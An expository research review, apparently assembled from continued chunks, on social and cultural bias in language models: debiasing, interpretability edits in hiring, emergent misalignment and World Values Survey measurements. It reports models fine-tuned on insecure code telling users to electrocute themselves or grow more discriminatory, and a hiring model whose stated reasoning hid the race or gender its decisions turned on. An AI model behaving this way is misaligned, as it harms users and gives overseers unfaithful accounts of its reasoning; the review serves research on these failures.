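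The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Jin and colleagues reduced bias while training the model on a real task, usually one similar to the final task, whereas Steed and colleagues adjusted the representation of words before any such training. Steed and colleagues argue that the two sets of results are consistent because both show that fine-tuning can partly overwrite earlier biases. Fine-tuning can presumably also overwrite earlier improvements.

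Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, studied this problem, known as the relearning of bias. They reduced gender bias in BERT with gender-swapped text, then fine-tuned it on ordinary datasets, varying how many sentences contained words about women. Bias usually rose again, and rose more with larger datasets. The debiased models' StereoSet scores reached about 55% at most, while models that had not been debiased could end up about as biased as the original BERT. Fine-tuning therefore removed only part of the benefit. Liu and colleagues describe the bias score before fine-tuning as an approximate lower limit on the score afterwards.

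Another option is to give the model instructions or examples in the prompt, without changing its weights. *The Gaps between Fine Tuning and In-context Learning* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin, 2025) compared this with fine-tuning in eight small models. The correlation between general bias scores and bias on practical tasks was 0.29 to 0.44 when the models learned the task from examples in a prompt, and −0.02 to 0.25 when they were fine-tuned on it. Reducing bias through prompts also lowered performance less than fine-tuning did. With only eight models, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the stronger correlation with prompting is still uncertain.

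Sivakumar and colleagues tried several prompt-based methods and found that none consistently broke the link between a model's original biases and the biases in its answers.

Nobody has reported whether the improvement in *Aligned but Blind* would last through further fine-tuning. If a company trained the early-layer model on customer emails, the model's representation of the racial meaning of "black" might weaken, since few of those emails would use the word that way.

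### An experiment that would settle the question

The best test of the explanation in *Aligned but Blind* would separate the two things its examples taught. Researchers could make four datasets with the same number of examples, all in the same format and of similar length.

| Dataset | Do "black" and "white" refer to race? | Do the outputs discuss inequality? | Example of an output |
|---|---|---|---|
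| 1 | Yes | Yes | Black and White applicants face different treatment |
| 2 | Yes | No | Black and White residents live in both districts |
| 3 | The words don't appear | Yes | Older applicants face different treatment |
| 4 | The words don't appear | No | Trains serve both districts |

The fourth dataset would show how much the scores change after any fine-tuning, which Bartl and Leavy's experiment couldn't show. If the effect comes from the racial meaning of the words, the second dataset should reduce bias about as much as the first. If it comes more from talk of inequality, the third should reduce bias more than the second, especially on BBQ. If only the first dataset reduced bias, the model would apparently need both.

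The tests should become less and less similar to the training. Researchers could start with word association using "black" and "white", then use names, other groups, the BBQ benchmark, and finally a realistic task such as ranking CVs. Kumar and colleagues found that the same model can look biased on one task and fair on another, so a good result on one test wouldn't be enough to show that wider bias had fallen. Researchers should also count non-answers separately at every step, and test general ability to check whether the model has just become worse at answering questions.

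Each dataset also needs several training runs. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of a small model that differed only in the random settings used in pretraining, and the copies' CrowS-Pairs scores for bias about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points. Differences between fine-tuning runs may be smaller, but a single run per dataset couldn't rule them out as the cause of a change in bias. Repeating the experiment with models from other developers would show whether the effect is specific to Llama 3.

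Finally, the researchers should fine-tune each model again on ordinary text and repeat the tests. The results would strongly support the claim that narrow training reduces wider bias if the models trained on the narrow task ranked CVs more fairly than the comparison models while answering just as many questions, and kept most of that advantage in fairness after the further training. The same design could test gender-neutral words by comparing models trained on the Tiny Heap with models trained on the original passages.

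## Why would a small change in training spread to other behaviour?

A language model uses the same weights to choose a pronoun, rank job applicants and write a bedtime story, so fine-tuning it on one of these tasks changes weights that the others depend on. Its behaviour on the other tasks may also change, depending on what the tasks share inside the model. Some researchers have looked for these shared parts directly, by tracing gender bias through a model. Others have trained models on narrow sets of bad examples and checked what else got worse.

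### One feature, several tasks

Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers for every token. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that represents a property, such as a person being female. Researchers often describe a feature as a direction, because the further the numbers lie along it, the more strongly the model represents that property. Later layers can use the same feature to choose a pronoun, invent a first name or judge a CV.

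In a much simplified, invented example, the word "nurse" sets a model's female feature to 2. The model multiplies the feature by 0.5 to get a score of 1 for writing "she", and by 0.1 to get a score of 0.2 for suggesting part-time work. A developer then trains the model not to write "she" after "nurse". If training lowers the feature to 0, both scores fall to 0, and the stereotype no longer makes the model more likely to suggest part-time work. If training instead lowers the 0.5 multiplier to 0, the pronoun changes but the career advice stays the same.

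Both solutions do equally well on the pronoun examples, so a shared feature could let a reduction in bias spread but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Tracing gender bias through a model

Researchers can look for a gender feature by training a small separate program, called a probe, to predict gender from a model's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain information about gender, but the model may not use it. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses this information by changing parts of the model and observing the output. They worked mainly with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

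1. They gave the model "The nurse said that". It gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14.
2. They replaced "nurse" with "man". The probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The ratio had risen more than ninetyfold, which is the total effect of the change.
3. They put "nurse" back, but set one internal component to the value it had taken for "man". If the ratio rose, that component carried part of the effect.

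The third step establishes cause because the two runs use the same sentence and differ only in the one component. Medical researchers can't make this comparison, because they can't give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time.

A few components produced most of the effect. The small version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which control how much the model draws on each earlier word. On WinoBias sentences, changing 10 of them had as much effect as changing all 144. The individual neurons with the strongest effects were in the representation of the job title and in the first layer. For singular "they", the effects were spread much more evenly across the layers, so GPT-2 apparently had no compact feature for gender-neutral reference that training could have strengthened.

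However, the components that Vig and colleagues found with this method carry ordinary information about gender as well as stereotypes. A model needs that information to write correctly, for example to use "he" for "man". This overlap supports the idea of shared features, but it also means that removing such a component could impair the model's writing.

Training can change these early components. *What Changed?* (2022) applied the same analysis to models fine-tuned to reduce gender bias. The total effect was smaller than in the original model, and the neurons that changed most were in the first two layers.

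Shared components may also explain why the models that Sivakumar and colleagues tested had nearly the same job stereotypes whether they continued a text or answered a question. Almost all of the models' attention heads were equally active in both formats. But the researchers only compared this activity and didn't change it, so this is weaker evidence than Vig and colleagues' experiment.

Later work makes it look less likely that a bias has one fixed location. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) studied how four models tend to continue prompts about "us" more positively than prompts about "them". They ranked the connections between components by their estimated influence on this bias. Disrupting the top 1% of connections in Llama 3 8B cut its bias score by 35.6%, compared with 9.9% for the same number of random connections. Disrupting the top connections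 also made the model much worse at general language tasks.

When Prama and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare's works, which have nothing to do with the test, the most important connections also changed. GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its 300 top connections for positive treatment of "us", Llama 3 8B kept about half, and Llama 2 7B kept 2%. Some of this change may be reordering among connections of nearly equal rank. In Llama 3, positive treatment of "us" and negative treatment of "them" shared only a third of their top connections, so training that reduces one could easily leave the other in place.

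### Editing race and gender in simulated hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether a feature found in one task also affects another. They found directions for race and gender using short, artificial scenarios, then edited those directions while models used real CVs to decide whether to interview people.

To find the gender direction, they averaged a model's internal numbers over scenarios about men, did the same for women, and took the difference. They then moved every text to the midpoint between the two groups:

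edited state = original state − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If texts about men averaged 3 along the direction and texts about women averaged −1, the midpoint would be 1. A man's CV at 2.5 and a woman's at −0.5 would both move to 1, and the rest of each state would stay the same. Karvonen and Marks made this change for every token in every layer, without retraining the model.

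They compared the edit with four anti-bias prompts, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In a simple hiring task, the prompts alone kept bias close to zero. When they added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture, the same prompts stopped working reliably. Mistral Small's gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

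The gaps favored Black candidates over White ones and, usually by a smaller margin, women over men. They persisted when the researchers removed all diversity-related phrases from the company description. Having models explain their reasoning first removed the racial gap in the three commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

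The researchers could edit only the four open models, where the edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every case and under 1 point in most. The anti-bias prompts stayed in place, so the comparison is between prompts alone and prompts with editing. General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the reduction, because scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 points, and acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points.

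The edit also worked when a CV gave no name and only mentioned an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly White university. So a direction learned from explicit labels and names in artificial scenarios affected how models used a different clue in real CVs. This is the best evidence here that one feature can serve quite different tasks. The result may not hold for every model. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier study by Nguyen and Tan, in which a similar edit roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompt format changed.

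The experiment doesn't show that training on a narrow task would change the same feature, because Karvonen and Marks chose the direction and edited it themselves. They also note that an edited model may still associate nurses with caregiving. Moving every candidate to the midpoint can reduce the gap whichever group the model favors, whereas training on positive text about women could have widened the gender gap in this hiring task, because the models already preferred women.

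### When narrow training makes a model worse

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the first demonstration, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then sometimes told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to make quick money (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Other researchers have produced similar effects by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

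Domingues and colleagues measured discrimination separately from other bad behavior, which makes their study especially relevant to social bias. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and calculated how much of the remaining room for bad behavior each model had used up:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model discriminated in 10% of its answers before training and 28% afterwards, its shift would be 0.2, because the rate rose by 18 percentage points out of a possible 90. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced an average shift of 0.18 for discrimination, even though the same models scored 0.00 on the eight questions researchers usually use to detect emergent misalignment. Training on matched harmless answers had almost no effect overall.

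Training with no social content can apparently increase social bias. The effect varied greatly between models. Averaged over all the datasets, the shift for discrimination was 0.70 in Ministral 3 14B, 0.33 in Llama 3.3 70B and almost zero in Qwen3.8 27B. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset. They also scored discrimination against reference answers, so some of the shift could reflect lost ability rather than more bias. Ministral, which had the largest shift, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability.

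### Persona, intent or an easier solution?

Researchers disagree about why the harm spreads. One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, and training on bad examples strengthens the features for malicious ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found such features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that researchers can find the relevant part of a model's internal state before any harmful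 training, so it isn't just a by-product of that training.

A second explanation is that a model learns from the intent its training examples imply as well as from their content. A programmer who gives a customer flawed code without a warning is probably careless or malicious, but the same code is harmless if a teacher requested it for a lesson on security. The original experiment included a control for intent, and Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) note in *An Emergent Mirage* that training on matched control data didn't cause the effect. This explanation overlaps with the first, since malicious intent implies a malicious character.

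The third explanation is that behaving badly everywhere may be easier to learn than behaving badly only when someone asks about, say, investments. In the nurse example, the equivalent would be lowering the shared feature instead of the pronoun's own multiplier. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) changed during training on risky financial advice. None of these schedules produced a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved meaningfully better on other questions. They tested only one model and one dataset.

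Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenge the idea that a model switches to an evil persona. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal state. After harmful training, answers were more harmful for prompts closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models simply told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts individual answers, because the researchers averaged up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer for each model.

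Li and colleagues also found that changing only the format of the training data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They found no single misalignment direction that worked for every model. In a version of OLMo trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code instead raised them to 15.3%.

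These results are evidence against a single mechanism behind all bad behavior, but they don't rule out persona features. Fine-tuning could strengthen a malicious persona mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because supporters of each explanation have used different models, data and training methods.

### Can old bird names bring old values with them?

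In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning models on outdated bird names made them answer questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a nineteenth-century persona. This experiment is a closer comparison for training on pronouns or job titles than training on bad medical advice is, because outdated words usually aren't harmful in themselves.

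A model that answers as if it were 1850 might also give the opinions of 1850 about women or race, but adopting the period doesn't establish that it has adopted those opinions. It could name an old invention as the latest technology and still give a modern answer about whether women should vote, because post-training has dealt with women's rights far more than with dates. To find out whether the social views spread too, researchers would have to train one model on old bird names and another on current ones, then compare them on tests such as BBQ and CV ranking.

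Ye and colleagues' own experiments show that the change of period isn't limited to bird names. They used an automated search to find training datasets of about 150 examples that look ordinary but cause one of eight unexpected behaviors. One of these was answering as if in the nineteenth century, which they tested with questions such as what year it is. They searched using a small Qwen model, but 85% of the datasets for this behavior also had the effect in all five other models they tried.

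These datasets don't show how often ordinary training has such effects, because the search selected datasets that had them. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers retrained a model on the same data. They were also hard to predict. When 21 machine-learning researchers read some of the datasets and guessed what behavior each would cause, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Developers who train a model on neutral job titles may likewise be unable to predict the side effects by reading the examples.

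### What this predicts for reducing bias

Suppose a developer trains a model to write "firefighter" instead of "fireman". If the persona explanation is right, the training might strengthen features for the kind of writer who prefers neutral titles, and so reduce other gender stereotypes. It might also shift the model towards that writer's opinions on taxes or immigration, much as steering one cultural value can change others. If implied intent matters most, the effect should be larger when the examples make clear that the aim is to avoid assumptions about gender, because "firefighter" alone is an ordinary word that implies very little about the writer's aims.

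Li and colleagues' results suggest a more limited effect, with most of the improvement on prompts that resemble the training data. This fits Bartl and Leavy's experiment with gender-neutral words fairly well, since scores improved consistently on only one of five measures. The race-awareness training in *Aligned but Blind* had a wider effect, but its examples discussed racial inequality openly, so they were closer to the later test questions.

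Fairness may spread less easily than harm. Zhang and colleagues point out that harmful fine-tuning may partly work by overwriting what a model learned in post-training, so that older patterns return. Those patterns include stereotypes, so training that reduces bias can't rely on restoring fairer behaviour from before post-training.

The training signal is also weaker. Every example in a dataset of dangerous medical advice is clearly bad, whereas a sentence containing "firefighter" is compatible with almost any view about women. Apparent improvements need more checking than apparent harm, because a model that has become less capable can appear fairer on tests like CrowS-Pairs.

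The most direct evidence comes from Rao and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to undo the broad misalignment, and the model then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With answers of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again. This was still an easier task than reducing a stereotype, because the safe examples only had to restore the model's original behavior.

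## How are a model's cultural values measured?

Researchers can measure social bias by comparing what a model writes about two groups of people. To measure a model's cultural values, they need an outside reference, usually the World Values Survey. Many studies find that models' survey answers lean Western, but this result is hard to interpret because the answers can change with the layout of the question and often don't match a model's choices in other tasks.

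### The World Values Survey and its map

The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family, politics and morals since the 1980s, in rounds called waves. Its seventh wave included 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers often combine it with the European Values Study, which includes many of the same questions.

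The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the questions to place countries on a map with two axes.

- **Traditional to secular-rational values** (bottom to top). People at the traditional end give more importance to religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms.
- **Survival to self-expression values** (left to right). People at the survival end put economic and physical security first. Those at the self-expression end give more weight to tolerance, gender equality, political participation and quality of life.

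The ten questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified, which national goals matter most, and which qualities children should learn.

To draw the map, researchers first put all the answers on a common scale. If people rate the importance of God at 7 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, an answer of 4 becomes −1. Principal component analysis then finds the two weighted sums of the ten answers that capture the most variation between people, and these become the map's axes. A country's position is the average position of its respondents. A model's answers go through the same steps, so researchers can measure the straight-line distance between the model and each country. For example, a model at (3, 1) is 5 units from a country at (0, −3).

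*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes that independent studies have found similar axes. But the two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so two people at the same point can still disagree about a lot.

The main alternative comes from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who described national cultures on six dimensions. These are acceptance of unequal power, individualism versus collectivism, "masculinity" versus "femininity" (roughly, competition versus care), avoidance of uncertainty, long-term versus short-term orientation, and indulgence versus restraint. Researchers measure them with a 24-question survey. Scores on these dimensions can't be converted into positions on the Inglehart-Welzel map, so it is hard to compare studies that use different frameworks.

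### Five GPT models on the map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for later work in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten questions in English. The prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question" and allowed only an answer from the survey's scale. For every model except GPT-3, they averaged the results over ten wordings of "average human being", such as "typical person" or "world citizen". They compared the results with survey data from 107 countries and territories, collected from 2005 to 2022.

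All five models gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. The models consistently leaned towards self-expression, while their positions between traditional and secular values varied, with no trend over time. Tao and colleagues suggest that the lean could come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of OpenAI's American developers, but their experiment can't separate these causes.

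They then asked the model to answer as an average person born and living in a specific country, such as Thailand, a method they call cultural prompting. The table shows the average distance between a model's answers and each country's real position.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Share of countries where naming helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
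| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country reduced the error in most cases, but the average error was still 1.57, about the distance between Uruguay and GPT-4o's default position. The effect also varied by country. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

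### What newer models do

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test without country names on twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including three versions of the Chinese model Qwen, all fell on the self-expression side.

On this version of the map, the average country is at about (0.38, −0.01) because of how the axes are scaled. GPT-4o, which was prompted to answer as an average human being, was at (3.66, 0.18), more than 3 units too far towards self-expression. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the average country, at (1.28, 0.39).

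Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text explains the lean, because the Chinese models share it and a model designed for Arabic speakers wasn't positioned near Arab countries. This evidence is fairly weak because the Arabic model was one of the two without a valid position, and Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compares four newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with survey data from 40 countries. Each model was asked to estimate what share of a population would choose each option, rather than to give one answer. The paper also uses a smaller scale, on which the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

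When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real positions. Placing every country at the centre would have given a smaller error, about 0.40. Naming the country reduced the error to between 0.15 (Gemini) and 0.24 (Qwen), a fall of 61% to 71%. For the three newest models in Tao and colleagues' study, the fall was 35% to 39%. Part of the difference may be due to the change in method and the smaller set of countries, but newer models seem to encode more information about how national values differ.

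That knowledge is uneven and somewhat out of date. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries and territories with the largest errors. Three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression. Daryani and colleagues also compared each model's picture of a country with past survey waves, and the best match was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest survey. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically captured only 45% to 68% of the change.

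### Comparing whole distributions of answers

A country doesn't have one opinion about abortion, so a single answer from a model can't match it properly. Researchers can instead compare the share of people who choose each option with the model's share for that option:

distance = ½ × sum of the absolute differences between the shares

Suppose 40% of a country's people strongly agree with a statement, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree, while a model's shares for the same answers are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The differences are 30, 10, 10 and 30 percentage points, which add up to 80. Half of this is 40 points, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.4. This is the share of people who would have to change their answer for the distributions to match. The sum is halved because each change lowers one answer's share and raises another's. A distance of 0 means the distributions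 are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

Averages can hide such differences. If half of a country strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, its average is in the middle of the scale. A model that splits its answers evenly between "agree" and "disagree" has the same average, but the distance between the country's answers and the model's is 1.

The formula ignores the order of the options, so a move from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as much as a move to "strongly disagree". An alternative is to count how many steps along the scale people would have to move. In the first example, this is an average of one step per person.

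It isn't obvious how to get a distribution of answers from a model. Repeating a question many times measures how much the model's answers vary, which needn't match how much people disagree. Daryani and colleagues cite Meister and colleagues, who found that asking a model to state the percentage for each answer gives more accurate results. But this method mainly tests what the model knows about a country. Survey results are public, and a model could estimate them well for Egypt while still giving Egyptian users advice based on American values.

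### Does skill in a language bring its speakers' values?

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values more closely. The study prompted three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese.

The researchers prompted a model to imagine surveying random people on a topic and to write their replies. GPT-3.5 then labelled each reply as for or against. The researchers calculated the share in favour of each topic and compared these shares with real survey results using rank correlation. This checks whether the model puts topics in the right order of popularity, so a model that overestimated support for every topic by 20 points could still get a perfect score of 1.

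Gemma models with better language skills matched local values better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, the link was positive and statistically significant only in English, and models with better Dutch matched Dutch values less well. Each of these two families has three models, so the trends could easily depend on one model. The published version by Rystrøm and colleagues adds a third family, OLMo, whose results were also inconsistent.

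The best correlations with survey results were only about 0.4. Five of the six original models matched American values better than local ones when writing in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. How consistently a model answered the same question predicted its match with local values better than its language skills did, so random variation probably explains part of the poor results.

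Other studies also suggest that changing the prompt's language is an unreliable way to change a model's values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that models' value profiles were almost the same whichever language the questionnaire was in, with correlations of at least 0.95. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), models' political leanings shifted with the language of the prompt, but the shifts had no detectable connection with the values of that language's speakers. The comparison covered only 16 languages, so it could have missed a moderate connection.

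### Giving the model a job instead of a country

In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) replaced the country in Tao and colleagues' prompt with a job, as in "an average human being working as an accountant". They tested 234 occupations on five open-weight models from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

The answers for most jobs stayed in the Western part of the map but shifted in recognisable directions. Those for designers, therapists and community organisers were far towards self-expression, near Protestant Europe. Those for auditors, actuaries and cybersecurity analysts were more secular and less self-expressive, which put them closer to East Asian countries. The answers for police and military officers moved towards survival values, and those for pastors towards traditional values.

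These look like job stereotypes, but Eren and colleagues had no survey of real workers to compare them with, so we can't tell whether they are wrong. Real pastors presumably do value religion more than dancers do. The researchers also used ChatGPT to draw up the list of occupations. The shift in values matters in practice because many people start a prompt with "You are an experienced auditor" to get better work, and they may unintentionally change the values in the answer. The study tested only multiple-choice survey answers, so it's unknown whether the shift also appears in work such as an audit report.

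### Do the answers form a stable profile?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that these surveys may measure the design of the test more than the model's values. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions and changed only the layout, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, this often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Layout could therefore affect a model's answers more than a typical difference between countries.

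Leaving out a neutral option can also create an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues later found a similar ranking when they forced the model to prefer one country's lives. When they added "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

They also found that models did poorly when told to answer like people from 15 countries. The average distance between models' and people's answers was 6.14 times the distance between the answers of people in different countries, or 1.94 times with prompts that a program had optimised. These ratios probably exaggerate the failure, because a national average falls between the options on the scale, whereas a model has to pick one. This adds distance even if the model picks the most popular answer.

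A further problem is that models may agree with almost anything. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues that gave 56 models questionnaires with opposing statements, like "I enjoy taking risks" and "I avoid taking risks". People who agree with one statement tend to disagree with the other (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), but the models' answers were positively correlated (+0.61 to +0.81).

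Nguyen and Ahmad measured the instability for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over prompt wordings) ÷ spread between models

If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.2 over repeated runs and 0.7 over different wordings, and the models' average answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, the ratio of noise to differences between models is (0.2 + 0.7) ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. The noise is then larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map. That is more than GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' study when they named the country in the prompt.

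However, the ratio compares noise with differences between models, not between countries. If every model gave nearly the same answer, the ratio could be high even though all of them were clearly far from Jordan. Unstable answers make it hard to say whether GPT-4o is closer to Finland or the Netherlands, but Nguyen and Ahmad still found a broad lean towards self-expression.

Models' rankings may also be steadier than their scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable options that reflect opposite ends of one of the map's axes. The models' scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale with the topic or the role the model had to play, but their order stayed similar, including when 11 of the models were tested in Russian. But the option that counted towards the score was the second one in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify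 it automatically. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore have a stable rank for a reason unrelated to values.

Some models give very repeatable answers. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, gave Hofstede's survey to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. When they told it to answer as a Saudi instead of an American, its answers moved, under all eight ways of asking, in the direction Hofstede's scores predict.

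Khan and colleagues don't consider such tests fundamentally invalid, and they accept that cultural profiles may hold up in particular circumstances. When they grouped 65 countries using only one or two of Hofstede's dimensions, the groups hardly resembled those based on all six. This was true of the human data as well as the models' answers, so it is a reason to distrust short surveys of people too. They also showed that layout affects models' answers, but didn't measure how much the same changes would affect people's.

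### Do survey answers match advice, decisions and stories?

Answering a survey question is a narrow linguistic task. Tao and colleagues point out that how people answer surveys has some connection with how they behave, but that we can't assume the same of models.

*Knowing But Not Doing* compared ten leading models' answers to a values questionnaire with their choices in realistic scenarios. The correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people, so the models were not much less consistent. Changing the wording of the prompt affected the models' choices in scenarios less than their questionnaire answers, which suggests that scenarios may be the better way to measure values. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) also found a poor match between six models' stated values and their actions, and the gap varied with culture and topic.

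The match may be worse when models write freely. Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, a study of open-weight models that found a median correlation of 0.04 between questionnaire answers and written responses to situations. They also cite Kovač and colleagues, who found correlations below 0.3 between models' stated values and their choices in a donation task. STONIC and *Knowing But Not Doing* both used a questionnaire based on a different theory of values, so they are only indirect evidence about the Inglehart-Welzel map.

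The mismatch may arise because a questionnaire makes its subject obvious. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) argues that models may give socially desirable answers to questionnaires, so it examines the personal advice models give about careers and families. Scenarios such as those in *GYROval* and *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) are a compromise because they describe a situation but still limit the model's answers.

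Some older evidence suggests an American lean in ordinary writing tasks. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2021 in which the base version of GPT-3 summarised texts from several cultures. Its summaries presented an Australian firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel as an argument for controlling immigration. It changed the values in United Nations documents less. The researchers chose the texts and interpreted the summaries themselves, so these cases don't show how often such changes happened. The cases also fit the map only partly, because an argument for controlling immigration hardly suggests the tolerance found in GPT models' later survey answers.

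## How can a model be brought closer to a culture's values, and at what cost?

A company in Jordan may not want a chatbot whose survey answers resemble those of Finns. The company could mention Jordan in the prompt, fine-tune the model on Jordanians' answers, or use activation steering to change the model's internal state while it runs. All three methods can bring a model's survey answers closer to those of a country's people. There is less evidence that they change what the model does on other tasks, and a closer match can hide disagreement within the country or reproduce the majority's prejudices.

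### Naming the country in the prompt

Tao and colleagues found that telling a GPT model to answer as someone from a particular country usually improved the match. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way the prompt mentions the country matters. They asked four newer models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic for Jordan and Spanish for Mexico.

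They measured the distance between a model's answer to the plain English question and the answers of the country's people, on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured it again with each of four prompts. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the distance, with Jordan as an example. A negative number means the model's answers moved further from people's.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
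|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question in the local language, with no country | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Jordan" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Jordan" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

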